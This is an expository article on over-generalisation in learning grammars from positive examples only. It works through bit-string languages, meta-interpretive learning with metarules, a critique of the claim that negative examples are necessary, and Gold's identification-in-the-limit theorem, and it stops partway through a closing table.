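# Over-generalisation in learning grammars from positive examples only

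## Bit-strings, grammars and positive examples

Grammatical inference is the problem of finding a grammar from examples of the strings it produces. A child who learns the rules of English from hearing some of its sentences has solved a version of this problem. De la Higuera's *Grammatical Inference* traces the field to three historical roots: the linguistics of how children acquire a language, the mathematical theory of guessing a rule from its instances, and pattern recognition, where an engineer may describe a handwritten letter as a string of pen directions and then look for a grammar that covers all the ways people write it.

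A learner who sees only positive examples can adopt a grammar that allows too much. Vitányi and Chater (2017) give an English example in *Identification of Probabilities*. Speakers accept "I like singing", "I like to sing" and "I enjoy singing". By analogy they should also accept "I enjoy to sing", but they don't. A child who turns the analogy into a rule has over-generalised, and ordinary conversation will not contradict the rule, because other speakers simply never say the sentence. Correction might help, but some children, perhaps all, get little useful correction and ignore what they get. Most children stop making such errors anyway, which is why psychologists as well as mathematicians have studied the problem.

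Theorists study the problem of over-generalisation in a setting with no meanings or speakers and as few as two symbols, where a reader can check every step by hand.

### Strings, languages and grammars

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, such as {0,1}. A string is a finite sequence of symbols from the alphabet, and strings of zeros and ones, such as 0, 10 and 1100, are called bit-strings. The empty string has no symbols. A language is any set of strings, finite or infinite. For example, the set containing only 10 is a language, and so is the set of all bit-strings with an even number of ones. The set of all bit-strings, including the empty string, is the universal language, usually written {0,1}*, where the star means "any number of symbols, in any order".

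A grammar is a finite description of a language. In *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956), Chomsky required that a grammar produce all of the strings in the language "and only these". A learner can therefore fail by missing strings that belong to the language or by including strings that do not. Chomsky also concluded that most languages have no grammar, because finite descriptions can be put in a numbered list, while there are too many sets of strings over an alphabet for any such list. The languages discussed below all have very short grammars.

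Such a grammar consists of rewriting rules, each of which gives a string that may replace the start symbol, S, which is not part of the alphabet. A derivation begins with S and applies rules until only zeros and ones are left.

Let 1^n0^n stand for the language of n ones followed by n zeros, with n at least 1: 10, 1100, 111000 and so on without end. Two rules generate it:

S → 10
S → 1S0

To derive 111000, apply S → 1S0 twice and finish with S → 10:

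S ⇒ 1S0 ⇒ 11S00 ⇒ 111000

Each use of S → 1S0 adds a one on the left and a zero on the right, and S → 10 ends the derivation with one more of each. The counts therefore always match, and n can be any positive integer. Chomsky gave the same grammar with the letters a and b.

Now relax the condition. Let 1^n0^m be the language of ones followed by no more zeros than ones (n at least m, m at least 0). It takes in 1, 11 and 110 as well as every string of 1^n0^n, and also the empty string, where n and m are both 0. Three rules are enough:

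S → empty
S → 1S
S → 1S0

Here "empty" means that S disappears. The string 110 has the derivation

S ⇒ 1S ⇒ 11S0 ⇒ 110

The only rule that produces a 0 also produces a 1, so the 0s can never outnumber the 1s. The extra 1s come from the rule S → 1S.

The universal language needs three rules too:

S → empty
S → 0S
S → 1S

With these one can write any bit-string from left to right, choosing S → 0S or S → 1S according to the next symbol and stopping with S → empty. For 0110:

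S ⇒ 0S ⇒ 01S ⇒ 011S ⇒ 0110S ⇒ 0110

We can also use a grammar to check a given string. The grammar accepts the string if its rules can derive it. The grammar of the universal language accepts every string.

Different grammars can generate the same language. The rules S → 10 and S → 1S0 generate exactly the strings of 1^n0^n. The rules S → 10, S → T0 and T → 1S, with a helper symbol T, generate the same strings, since replacing S with T0 and then T with 1S has the same effect as S → 1S0. No method that uses only strings could tell these two grammars apart. A learner that arrives at either one has learned 1^n0^n, so the comparisons below are between languages.

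### Regular and context-free languages

A grammar is context-free if each of its rules replaces a single symbol, regardless of the symbols around it. All the grammars above are context-free. A language is context-free if some context-free grammar generates it.

A regular language meets the stricter condition that a machine with a fixed, finite number of internal states can recognise it by reading each string once from left to right. The universal language is regular because a one-state machine that accepts every string recognises it. Every finite language is also regular. Chomsky remarked that a bare list already counts as a finite-state grammar, though a trivial one.

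The language 1^n0^n is context-free but not regular, and Chomsky used it as the first of three examples of languages beyond the reach of finite-state grammars. A machine that accepts it has to keep track of how many ones it has read, and a fixed number of states cannot hold an arbitrarily large count. Suppose a machine with k states did accept exactly 1^n0^n. The k + 1 strings 1, 11, 111 and so on, up to k + 1 ones, outnumber the states, so two of them, say i ones and j ones with i smaller than j, leave the machine in the same state. Since it accepts j ones followed by j zeros, it must also accept i ones followed by j zeros, which is outside the language. That string has more zeros than ones, so the same argument shows that the language 1^n0^m with m ≤ n is not regular either.

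A larger language does not necessarily need a more powerful grammar. For example, the largest language over bit-strings, which contains all of them, is among the easiest to describe.

### Examples, hypotheses and consistency

The target language is the language a learner is supposed to find. A positive example is a string that belongs to the target and is presented as such, and a negative example is a string presented as lying outside it. If the target is 1^n0^n, then 1100 can be a positive example and 110 a negative one. Linguists have mostly left negative examples out of their models of how people learn languages, and de la Higuera says they generally agree on this.

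A hypothesis is a grammar that the learner proposes for the target language. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, describe a learner that receives examples one at a time and may revise its hypothesis after each one, without ever knowing for certain that the current one is right.

A hypothesis is consistent with the examples if it accepts every positive example seen so far and no negative one. This is a weak requirement, because infinitely many languages agree on any finite set of strings and differ elsewhere. If all the examples are positive, the condition on negative examples rules nothing out, so any grammar that accepts every example is consistent, however many other strings it accepts.

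### Four languages that fit the same three strings

In *Self-Supervised Inductive Logic Programming*, Patsantzis (2026) gave a learning program the strings 10, 1100 and 111000 as its labelled examples of 1^n0^n, all positive. Other languages fit these strings equally well, though most people who see them will guess 1^n0^n at once.

One language is more general than another when it contains every string of the other and some more. A learner that merely memorises its examples has the set {10, 1100, 111000}, which lies inside 1^n0^n. That language lies inside 1^n0^m, which lies inside the universal language. The table lists these four languages from narrowest to broadest, with the number of strings of at most 20 symbols in each.

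| Language | Rules | Strings of length 20 or less | A string missing from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| {10, 1100, 111000} | S → 10, S → 1100, S → 111000 | 3 | |
| 1^n0^n | S → 10, S → 1S0 | 10 | 11110000 |
| 1^n0^m | S → empty, S → 1S, S → 1S0 | 121 | 110 |
| {0,1}* | S → empty, S → 0S, S → 1S | 2,097,151 | 01 |

Over-fitting means proposing a language that contains little or nothing beyond the examples seen. In the extreme case, the language contains only those examples. Over-generalisation means proposing a language that contains strings outside the target. If the target is 1^n0^n, then 1^n0^m over-generalises because it contains 110, and the universal language over-generalises far more. *Problems in AI research and how the SP System may help* (2020) makes a similar distinction for children learning to speak. A grammar that generates the language plus some other utterances over-generalises,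 and one that generates only a subset of the language under-generalises. A hypothesis can have both faults. For example, the set {10, 1100, 111000, 01} contains 01, which is not in 1^n0^n, and misses nearly all of 1^n0^n.

Whether a hypothesis over-generalises depends on the target language as well as the hypothesis. If the three strings came from 1^n0^m, a learner that proposed 1^n0^m would be exactly right, and one that proposed 1^n0^n would have chosen too small a language. If they came from a language with only three strings, even 1^n0^n would be an over-generalisation. The sample is the same in every case, so the sample alone cannot determine which description applies.

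The candidate languages do not always form a sequence in which each contains the one before. Patsantzis tested learners on six languages, four of which contain 10, 1100 and 111000. These four are 1^n0^n, 1^n0^m, the language of all strings with as many ones as zeros in any order, and the language of balanced parentheses, with 1 as an opening parenthesis and 0 as a closing one. Balanced parentheses include 1010, which 1^n0^m lacks, while 1^n0^m includes 110, which has an unclosed parenthesis, so neither language contains the other. Both contain 1^n0^n, and both lie inside the universal language, which contains every bit-string.

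### What further examples can correct

Let the target be 1^n0^n again. A learner that has memorised the sample is wrong, and it can discover this as soon as 11110000 arrives, because its grammar rejects a string that belongs to the target. A learner that has proposed 1^n0^m gets no such signal. Its grammar accepts every new example, because a string with as many zeros as ones has no more zeros than ones. The negative example 110 would rule out both 1^n0^m and the universal language, whereas the negative example 01 would rule out only the universal language.

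*Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) shows how the most obvious learning procedure can over-generalise. The procedure works through a list of candidate languages that includes the target, keeping each language until an example falls outside it and then moving to the next. It would never leave the target, but if a larger language that contains the target comes earlier in the list, the procedure may stay there forever, because every example comes from the target and so belongs to the larger language too.

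If the four languages in the table are the only candidates, listing them from narrowest to broadest solves the problem. The procedure then finds the target, provided that every string of the target eventually appears. It leaves the memorised set after 11110000 appears, leaves 1^n0^n after a string such as 110, and moves to the universal language only after a string such as 01. However, a learner that can express any grammar has infinitely many candidates, and by a theorem that E. Mark Gold published in 1967, no ordering of them makes the procedure succeed for every target.

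After seeing 10, 1100 and 111000, that learner can write down grammars for all four languages in the table, and all four are consistent with those strings. Suppose the target is 1^n0^n. Any new example will eliminate the memorised set. However many more examples the learner reads, none will contradict the grammar that accepts every string.

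## The maximally general background theory and the grammar that accepts everything

A learner can propose the grammar of all bit-strings only if it can express that grammar. In inductive logic programming, the branch of machine learning in which Patsantzis works, a person usually determines in advance what the learner can express by supplying the pieces from which it builds its hypotheses. Patsantzis supplied pieces general enough to express every context-free grammar over 0 and 1, including the universal grammar, which accepts every bit-string.

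### Learning rules from facts

Inductive logic programming (ILP) represents the examples, the learner's prior knowledge and what it learns as logical statements. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, introduce it with an example about four people. Alice and Bob are lego builders, Claire and Dave are estate agents, and Alice and Claire enjoy lego. Alice is happy and the other three are not. The learner has to find out what makes someone happy.

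Each of these facts is an atom, a predicate applied to one or more arguments, such as happy(alice). The facts about jobs and lego form the background theory, happy(alice) is a positive example, and happy(bob), happy(claire) and happy(dave) are negative examples. One rule that fits is

happy(A) ← lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A)

The arrow means "if" and the comma means "and", so anyone who builds lego and enjoys it is happy. A rule with exactly one atom to the left of the arrow is a definite clause. That atom is its head, and the atoms on the right are its body. A set of definite clauses is a logic program, and a program accepts an example if the example follows logically from the program and the background theory together.

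Without the three negative examples, many other rules fit, including happy(A) with no conditions, under which everyone is happy. That rule is the counterpart of the universal grammar for bit-strings.

### Grammars as logic programs

ILP researchers write a grammar as a logic program using a two-argument predicate s(X, Y), which means that removing some string of the language from the front of X leaves Y. The atom s(1100, ε), where ε is the empty string, means that 1100 belongs to the language. Patsantzis's three labelled examples are s(10, ε), s(1100, ε) and s(111000, ε).

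The background theory contains three clauses with no conditions, one for each symbol of the alphabet and one for the empty string:

one(1X, X)
zero(0X, X)
empty(X, X)

The first clause removes a 1 from the front of a string, so one(1100, 100) is true and one(0011, 011) is false. The second removes a 0 from the front, and the third removes nothing. These are first-order clauses because their variables stand for strings.

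The grammar rule S → 1S0 now becomes

s(A, B) ← one(A, C), s(C, D), zero(D, B)

and S → 10 becomes

s(A, B) ← one(A, C), zero(C, B)

The proof of s(1100, ε) starts with the longer clause, which removes a 1 and leaves 100. The shorter clause then removes 10 and leaves 0, and the last atom of the longer clause removes that 0 and leaves nothing. The proof follows the same steps as a derivation in the grammar.

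### Metarules and invented predicates

An ILP system also needs to know which clauses it may write. Muggleton, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *Meta-interpretive learning*, developed an approach in which the learner constructs its clauses while it tries to prove the examples. In later versions of the approach, the user supplies metarules, which are clauses with the predicate names left open. Patsantzis's example uses two. The first, Identity, has a single atom in its body:

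P(x, y) ← Q(x, y)

The second, Chain, has two, and whatever string the first of them leaves over goes on to the other:

P(x, y) ← Q(x, z), R(z, y)

In *Meta-interpretive learning of higher-order dyadic datalog* (Muggleton, Lin and Tamaddoni-Nezhad, 2015), the Chain metarule means that there are predicates P, Q and R such that, for all x, y and z, P(x, y) holds if Q(x, z) and R(z, y) hold. Metarules are second-order clauses because some of their variables stand for predicates.

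The logic programming language Prolog proves an atom by finding a clause whose head matches it and then proving the body of that clause. A meta-interpretive learner can also match the atom against the head of a metarule. It then looks for predicates that make the metarule's body true and records its choices. Substituting each record into its metarule gives a clause of the learned program.

To prove s(10, ε), the learner matches the atom with the head of Chain, because no clause for s exists yet. P becomes s, and the learner then has to prove Q(10, z) and R(z, ε). Since one(10, 0) and zero(0, ε) are both true, it can substitute "one" for Q and "zero" for R. The result is the clause for S → 10.

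The string 1100 needs more. The clause for S → 1S0 has three atoms in its body and Chain has room for two. The learner gets round this by inventing a predicate, a new name that means only what its clauses make it mean:

s(A, B) ← s_1(A, C), zero(C, B)
s_1(A, B) ← one(A, C), s(C, B)

In grammar notation, with T for s_1, these are S → T0 and T → 1S. Adding S → 10 gives the earlier grammar for 1^n0^n with a helper symbol, which is the program Patsantzis's system learned.

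Without invented predicates, Identity and Chain cannot express 1^n0^n. S is the only nonterminal, and each rule has at most two symbols on the right. Any rule that reuses S produces a string outside the language: S → 1S turns 10 into 110, S → S0 turns it into 100, and S → SS yields 1010. A grammar without such a rule generates only finitely many strings. Muggleton and colleagues found that their first example, the bit-strings with an even number of ones, also requires predicate invention. If the learner cannot invent a second state, the only grammar that fits their examples is the one that accepts every bit-string.

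### Fitting the background theory to the target

Before Patsantzis, users typically chose a background theory for each target and picked negative examples by hand. The choice of metarules can even make negative examples unnecessary. Suppose a user who wants 1^n0^n supplies these two templates, and allows only s for P and only "one" and "zero" for Q and R:

P(x, y) ← Q(x, z), R(z, y)
P(x, y) ← Q(x, z), P(z, u), R(u, y)

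Every string that the resulting grammars can generate has an even length of at least two. The learner can therefore prove 10 only with the clause for S → 10, and it can prove 1100 and 111000 only by adding the clause for S → 1S0. It learns exactly 1^n0^n from positive examples alone. It cannot learn the universal language, because that language contains strings of odd length.

This required the user to know the shape of the answer in advance. The same templates cannot express the language of strings with an even number of ones, which includes 0, or the language 1^n0^m, which includes 110. Patsantzis makes this objection to earlier meta-interpretive systems that learn from positive examples, or from a single one, because their users had selected a problem-specific background theory that prevented over-generalisation.

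Choosing metarules is difficult even for an expert, and Cropper and Dumančić call it a major challenge. Too many make the search unmanageable, and too few may exclude every good hypothesis. *Meta-Interpretive Learning as Metarule Specialisation* (2021) lists fourteen metarules for clauses with two-argument predicates and at most two atoms in the body, so there are many options even for short clauses. According to *Logical reduction of metarules* (2019), most earlier work either assumed that the user already had suitable metarules or used some without theoretical justification. That paper looked for minimal sets of metarules from which a learner could in theory learn any program in a whole fragment of logic.

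### One set of metarules for all context-free grammars

Patsantzis has a similar aim. A second-order definite normal form is a set of metarules, plus constraints on how the learner may fill them in, that is meant to suffice for every program in a class. Patsantzis derived the normal form for context-free grammars by hand, combining two textbook forms.

Chomsky normal form allows three kinds of rule, and every context-free grammar has an equivalent grammar that uses only these. The table shows how the three kinds correspond to Identity and Chain.

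| Rule in Chomsky normal form | Definite clause | Metarule |
|---|---|---|
| S → empty | s(x, y) ← empty(x, y) | Identity |
| A → BC | a(x, y) ← b(x, z), c(z, y) | Chain |
| A → 1 | a(x, y) ← one(x, y) | Identity |

In Greibach normal form, the right-hand side of every rule begins with a symbol of the alphabet, except that the rule S → empty is also allowed. This avoids left recursion. With the rule S → S0, Prolog normally tries to prove s(A, B) by first proving s(A, C), which requires applying the same rule to the same string again, without end.

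The constraints on Chain carry over much of Greibach's idea. The head must be s or an invented predicate. The first predicate in the body must be neither s nor the same as the head, and "empty" may not appear in the body. The program for 1^n0^n therefore uses the pair S → T0 and T → 1S. The equally correct pair S → 1T and T → S0 breaks the constraints because it puts s first in a body. Identity may join s to any background predicate, or any head to "empty". A third metarule, Tri-Chain, has three atoms in its body and makes some grammars quicker to find. Patsantzis used it only for palindromes.

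### Building the universal grammar

Three substitutions turn these metarules into the universal grammar.

| Metarule | Substitution | Clause | Grammar rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | P = s, Q = empty | s(x, y) ← empty(x, y) | S → empty |
| Chain | P = s, Q = one, R = s | s(x, y) ← one(x, z), s(z, y) | S → 1S |
| Chain | P = s, Q = zero, R = s | s(x, y) ← zero(x, z), s(z, y) | S → 0S |

All three satisfy the constraints. In the two Chain clauses, the head is s, the first predicate in the body is "one" or "zero", and "empty" does not occur. In the body, s appears only in second place, where the constraints permit it.

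The universal grammar and the program for 1^n0^n each have three clauses, so a learner that prefers the program with fewer clauses will not favour 1^n0^n over the universal grammar.

In some settings such a learner must choose the universal grammar. Metagol, the Prolog system of Muggleton and colleagues, has a version for regular languages that writes a grammar as a list of facts. Each fact either names an accepting state or gives the state that follows when the machine reads a 0 or a 1 in a particular state. Metagol looks for the shortest list that fits the examples. Suppose it receives 10, 1100 and 111000 and no negative examples. It needs at least three facts, one for an accepting state, one for reading a 1 and one for reading a 0. With only one fact for reading a 1, the machine can read both ones of 1100 only if that fact leads from the start state back to the start state. The single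 fact for reading a 0 must do the same for the two zeros. The only list of three facts that fits the strings therefore has one accepting state that loops on both symbols, which is the universal grammar.

Muggleton and colleagues also combined this version with one for context-free grammars. The combined system tries context-free grammars only if no regular grammar fits. With positive examples alone, some regular grammar always fits, because the universal grammar is regular, so the system would never learn a context-free grammar for 1^n0^n.

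The 2013 paper orders hypotheses from specific to general, with the universal grammar at the top. Merging all the states of any grammar that uses both symbols gives the universal grammar. A search from general to specific would try it first, so Metagol searches from specific to general among grammars of the same size. With the three strings above, the direction makes no difference, because only one grammar of the smallest size fits them.

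### Two meanings of "general"

Patsantzis also uses the three substitutions in a proof that the metarules are a normal form for all context-free grammars over two symbols. The proof only constructs the universal grammar, since Patsantzis reasons that the simplest way to show that metarules are a normal form is to build a maximally general program from them.

Patsantzis's formal definition of a maximally general background theory conflates two meanings of "general". A grammar is general if it accepts many strings, but a learner needs a background theory that is general in the sense that it can express many grammars. The definition requires that the theory be able to derive every atom of the target predicate, whether true or false of the target. Any theory that can express the universal grammar meets that condition, even if it can express little else.

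The gap in the proof appears with right-linear grammars, in which every rule has the form A → empty, A → 0B or A → 1B. Chain can produce exactly the last two kinds if Q must be "one" or "zero" and R must be neither. The three substitutions remain legal under this restriction, so the same proof would show that right-linear rules suffice for every context-free language. But right-linear grammars generate only regular languages, and the context-free language 1^n0^n is not regular.

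A background theory that could express every finite language but no infinite one would allow infinitely many hypotheses, none of which would be the universal grammar.

The proposition itself is true, and the normal-form encoding can carry its proof. Take any context-free grammar.

1. Rewrite it in Greibach normal form, with a start symbol S that appears on no right-hand side.
2. Break up each long rule with new helper symbols. For example, A → 1BC becomes A → 1D and D → BC. Both are instances of Chain, and neither has S or its own head first in the body.
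3. The constraints do not let Identity produce a rule such as B → 0 when B is a helper symbol. Remove such rules, and wherever B occurs in another rule, add a copy of that rule with 0 in its place.
4. Rules such as S → 0 and S → empty are instances of Identity.

None of these steps changes the language. For 1^n0^n, a suitable Greibach grammar has the rules S → 1Z, S → 1TZ, T → 1Z, T → 1TZ and Z → 0. After steps 2 and 3, and after dropping rules that can no longer finish a derivation, the grammar becomes S → 10, S → 1D, D → T0, T → 10 and T → 1D. It is two clauses longer than the program Patsantzis's system found, but it generates the same language. Chomsky normal form alone would not have been enough, because it allows rules such as A → AB, which the constraints on Chain forbid.

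Patsantzis gives a proof of the same kind for L-systems, grammars that rewrite all the symbols of a string at once and can draw fractals. Their normal form has five metarules, and the proof uses three of these to build an eleven-clause grammar that accepts everything. The other two are needed for L-systems that replace one symbol with several, such as the one that draws the dragon curve.

The background predicates also affect what a set of metarules can express. Muggleton, Lin and Tamaddoni-Nezhad showed that clauses with two-argument predicates and at most two atoms in the body can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, if the background theory contains predicates for the machine's instructions. With only "one", "zero" and "empty" as background, Identity and Chain yield only context-free grammars. The theory is maximally general for that class, which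 Patsantzis needs.

### The argument that negative examples are necessary

Patsantzis concludes that, without negative examples, no learner can distinguish any bit-string language from {0,1}*, and that learning 1^n0^n without over-generalising therefore requires them. Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. The background theory can express the universal grammar.
2. Every example is a string of the target language.
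3. The only thing that counts against a grammar is an example that it gets wrong.
4. Therefore nothing ever counts against the universal grammar.
5. If nothing counts against a grammar, the learner cannot tell its language from the target.
6. Therefore the learner cannot tell the target from {0,1}*.

The construction above establishes that the background theory can express the universal grammar (premise 1).

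Premise 2, that every example belongs to the target, is part of the problem's definition, but the argument also requires that the learner have no information about how the examples were chosen. If the learner had the information that the target's strings arrive shortest first, with none left out, the arrival of 1100 straight after 10 would show that no three-symbol string belongs to the language. This would rule out the universal grammar. Patsantzis's learner has no such information. It also receives unlabelled examples, strings from 1^n0^m that may or may not belong to the target, but the universal grammar accepts those too.

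Premise 3, that only a wrongly classified example counts against a grammar, accurately describes ordinary meta-interpretive learning. The learner first proves the positive examples to get a set of initial hypotheses, then tries to prove the negative examples and discards any hypothesis that accepts one. With no negative examples, the second step discards nothing. But a learner can also prefer some of the hypotheses that fit the examples to others. Patsantzis acknowledges one such case, a learner that over-fits its examples.

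The step from "nothing counts against it" to "cannot tell it apart" (premise 5) is the one that fails.

### Refuting a grammar and identifying a language

Suppose a learner knows that the target is either 1^n0^n or {0,1}* and, as in the earlier example with four languages, tries the narrower one first. It receives only positive examples, and every string of the target eventually appears. It guesses 1^n0^n until it sees a string outside that language, then switches permanently to {0,1}*.

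If the target is 1^n0^n, no string outside that language ever arrives, and the learner's initial guess of 1^n0^n is right from the beginning. If the target is {0,1}*, a string such as 0 or 01 must eventually arrive, and the learner then switches to the correct guess. It makes at most one wrong guess and needs no negative examples to tell the two languages apart.

The argument still holds for this learner up to step 4. When the target is 1^n0^n, no example ever contradicts the universal grammar. The learner succeeds because it prefers the smaller language even without a contradiction.

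The claim that the two languages "cannot be distinguished" is therefore true if it means that positive examples can never refute {0,1}* when the target is 1^n0^n, though they can refute 1^n0^n when the target is {0,1}*. The claim is false if it means that no learner can settle on the right language in both cases. A learner can settle on the right language without knowing that it has. After a million strings of 1^n0^n, this one has the correct answer, but the strings still fit both languages.

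The distinction narrows what the universal grammar can explain. Its presence among the hypotheses does not by itself prevent learning from positive examples only, since the two-language learner did well with it as one of only two options.

### Removing the universal grammar

Its absence does not help much either. Suppose someone removed every grammar of {0,1}* from the space of hypotheses. That is already hard to do, since no algorithm can decide, for every context-free grammar, whether it accepts all strings. But suppose it were done. The language of all bit-strings except 0 remains, and eight rules generate it:

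S → empty, S → 1A, S → 0B
A → empty, A → 0A, A → 1A
B → 0A, B → 1A

After a 1, the helper symbol A allows any continuation. After an initial 0, B requires at least one more symbol, so the grammar cannot generate the string 0. Every rule is an instance of Identity or Chain and satisfies the constraints. Among strings of at most 20 symbols, this grammar accepts 2,097,150, one fewer than the universal grammar. If the target is 1^n0^n, no positive example will contradict this grammar.

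Removing the language of all strings from the candidates still leaves the language of all strings except 1, and removing that one still leaves the language of all strings except 00. Positive examples of 1^n0^n cannot refute any language that contains 1^n0^n. These languages include 1^n0^m and, because infinitely many strings lie outside 1^n0^n, infinitely many languages that each leave out just one string.

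To prevent over-generalisation completely, the user would have to remove every language that strictly contains 1^n0^n. That requires knowing the target in advance, and the learner could not then find 1^n0^m if that were the target. The user would again have fitted the background theory to a single language.

The two-language learner's strategy of starting with the smaller language does not work when the background theory can express every context-free grammar, because the smallest language that fits any sample is the sample itself. A learner that always chose the smallest language would guess {10, 1100, 111000} after three strings and a set of four strings after the next, and would never propose 1^n0^n.

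## Gold's theorem on identification in the limit

Gold's theorem of 1967 shows that no rule for choosing a language, even one cleverer than always choosing the smallest, works for all context-free languages, or even for all regular ones, if the learner has to succeed whatever order the positive examples come in.

### Guessing without end

According to Lange and colleagues, Gold wanted a precise model of what it means to be "able to speak a language" in order to study how a machine might achieve it. The abstract of his 1967 paper, reprinted in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, describes the model. The learner knows a class of possible languages over one alphabet, and the target is one of them. At each of infinitely many steps, the learner receives one piece of information about the target and guesses which language it is. The learner identifies the target in the limit if,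 after some finite time, its guesses are all the same and all correct.

The information can come as a text or from an informant. A text is an endless list of strings from the target, in any order, in which every string of the target appears at least once. The string 10 repeated forever is a text for the language {10}, but not for 1^n0^n, because it leaves out 1100. An informant lists every string over the alphabet, in some order, and labels each as inside or outside the target.

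In *Language Identification in the Limit*, lecture notes for a Berkeley course, Shafer (2021) compares the learner to a scientist, whose theory may fit every observation so far without ever being conclusively confirmed.

Gold contrasted this with finite identification, in which the learner must eventually announce its answer and be correct. Suppose the candidates are 1^n0^m and the language of balanced parentheses. Each contains strings that the other lacks, so the learner can wait for one of these, such as 110 or 1010, and then announce its answer. If the candidates are instead 1^n0^n and {0,1}*, the two-language learner described earlier identifies both in the limit from text, but it can never safely announce 1^n0^n. With an informant, the learner could announce its answer as soon as it saw the label for 01.

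Identifying a single language is trivial. If the target is 1^n0^n, a learner can ignore its examples and always guess 1^n0^n. Gold therefore asked which classes of languages are identifiable, meaning that one learner identifies every language in the class from every text for that language.

The class of all finite languages is identifiable because the learner can always guess exactly the set of strings it has seen. If the target has seven strings, all seven will eventually appear, and from then on the guess is correct and never changes. The seventh string may take a very long time to appear, and the learner will never know that there isn't an eighth.

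### Forcing endless changes of mind

For each positive integer i, let B_i be the language of all bit-strings of length at most i. B_1 contains the empty string, 0 and 1, and B_2 adds 00, 01, 10 and 11. B_i has 2^(i+1) − 1 strings. Each language is contained in the next, and every bit-string belongs to B_i once i is at least the string's length, so their union is {0,1}*.

If the candidates are B_1, B_2, B_3, ..., where B_i contains all binary strings of length at most i, the learner can guess B_n, where n is the length of the longest string so far. That guess will be right as soon as a string of the maximum length has appeared. But if {0,1}* is also a candidate, no learner can identify the enlarged class from text.

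To prove this, take any learner at all, and let an opponent compose its text in stages.

1. The opponent lists all the strings of B_1, then keeps repeating them until the learner guesses B_1.
2. The opponent lists all the strings of B_2, then keeps repeating them until the learner guesses B_2.
3. The opponent continues in the same way with B_3, B_4 and so on, moving to the next language whenever the learner has guessed the current one.

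Suppose the opponent gets stuck at some B_i because the learner never guesses it. Then the learner has received every string of B_i and nothing else, which is a text for B_i, and has failed to identify B_i.

Suppose instead that the opponent never gets stuck. Then every bit-string eventually appears, so the learner is reading a text for {0,1}*. But it guesses B_1, later B_2, later B_3, and so on without end, so it never settles on one guess and fails to identify {0,1}*. In either case, the class contains a language that the learner fails to identify from some text.

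A learner is a fixed rule that turns the strings seen so far into a guess, so the opponent can work out a text that defeats it from the rule alone, without watching the learner. The philosopher Kent Johnson makes this point in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (2004), a paper on the theorem's reception, and gives the proof in a general form. It requires only an endless chain of languages, each strictly inside the next, and one further language that contains exactly the strings found somewhere in the chain.

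Every B_i is finite and therefore regular, and {0,1}* is regular too. A learner that could identify all the regular languages would also identify this smaller class, which is impossible. So the regular languages are not identifiable from text, and neither are the context-free languages, which include them.

This result applies directly to Patsantzis's background theory. It also supplies the condition missing from the argument from the universal grammar. Including {0,1}* among the candidates is a problem when they also include an infinite series of smaller languages whose union is {0,1}*.

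### Jumping too soon or waiting forever

Gold's own statement, Theorem I.8 of the 1967 paper, covers every superfinite class, which is a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language. Listing the strings of the infinite language and taking the first string, the first two, the first three and so on gives the chain of finite languages. For 1^n0^n the chain begins {10}, {10, 1100}, {10, 1100, 111000}. The finite languages together with 1^n0^n therefore form a class that no learner can identify from text, even though the class does not contain {0,1}*.

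A learner that only memorises the strings it has seen fails on this class because it never arrives at 1^n0^n. Another learner might memorise until it has seen three different strings of 1^n0^n and then guess 1^n0^n. If the target language contains only 10, 1100 and 111000, the text can present those three strings and then repeat 111000 forever. The learner keeps guessing 1^n0^n, and nothing in the text contradicts it. Raising the threshold to a thousand different strings doesn't help, because the learner then fails in the same way on a finite language of a thousand strings.

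A more careful learner could guess 1^n0^n whenever a new string arrives, but return to the memorised set if 1,000 examples in a row bring nothing new. If the target is finite, the new strings eventually run out, and the learner settles on the right answer 1,000 examples later. If the target is 1^n0^n and at least one new string arrives in every 1,000 examples, the learner is right from the start.

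The opponent defeats this learner by introducing new strings slowly. The text begins with 10 and 1,000 repeats of it, after which the learner switches its guess from 1^n0^n to {10}. Then 1100 appears, and the learner returns to 1^n0^n until another 1,000 repeats make it switch again, and so on. Every string of 1^n0^n eventually appears, so this is a proper text for 1^n0^n, but the learner changes its mind twice for each new string. The theorem relies on texts as contrived as this one. If the strings are instead drawn at random with fixed probabilities, some learners can do what the theorem rules out.

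Shafer gives a second proof, which shows that the jump is unavoidable. If a learner identifies an infinite language L, there must be a finite sequence of strings from L after which no further strings from L change its guess. Otherwise, the opponent could always find more strings of L that change the guess. By alternating these with a list of all the strings of L, the opponent could build a text for L on which the learner never settles.

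Shafer calls such a sequence a locking sequence. The learner's locked guess must be L, since the sequence could continue with a complete text for L. Now suppose the locking sequence is followed by its first string repeated forever. This is a text for a finite language, the set of strings in the sequence, but the learner still guesses L. Any learner that can identify an infinite language from text must therefore over-generalise on some finite one.

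The same argument shows that some classes are unidentifiable even though they contain no finite languages and so are not superfinite. The class of all languages that leave out exactly one bit-string is identifiable, because the learner can arrange the bit-strings in a fixed order and guess that the missing one is the first that has not yet appeared. But if {0,1}* joins the class, it is no longer identifiable. A locking sequence for {0,1}* contains only finitely many strings, so some string is not in it. A text for the language missing only that string can begin with the locking sequence, and the learner will then guess {0,1}* forever. Dana Angluin found the exact condition for identifiability in 1980.

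Because Gold's results are so restrictive, researchers have looked for weaker definitions of success. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) calls the results "drastically negative" and examines a learner that may give a list of several guesses and succeeds if the target stays on the list. Two guesses are enough for the class of the B_i and {0,1}*. The learner always lists {0,1}* and uses the other guess for the B_i that matches the longest string so far. No fixed number of guesses is enough for all the regular languages, because finite languages can build up to an infinite language, a series of infinite languages can build up to a larger one, and so on, and each layer needs another guess.

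### Texts and informants compared

Gold applied the two ways of presenting information to a series of classes, each contained in the next. The context-sensitive languages come after the context-free ones, and their grammars can make the replacement of a symbol depend on its neighbours. A language is recursive if some program can decide, for any string, whether it belongs, and always finishes. It is primitive recursive if the program needs only loops whose number of rounds is known before they start. A language is recursively enumerable if some program can list its strings, but there may be no way to find out that a string is not in the language, however long the list runs.

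Gold required the learner to be an algorithm. It could answer by naming either a program that decides which strings belong to the language (a tester) or one that lists them (a generator). The table, based on the appendix to Johnson's paper, shows which classes are identifiable.

| Class | From text | From informant | From primitive recursive text, answering with a generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All finite languages | yes | yes | yes |
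| All finite languages and one infinite regular language | no | yes | yes |
| Regular | no | yes | yes |
| Context-free | no | yes | yes |
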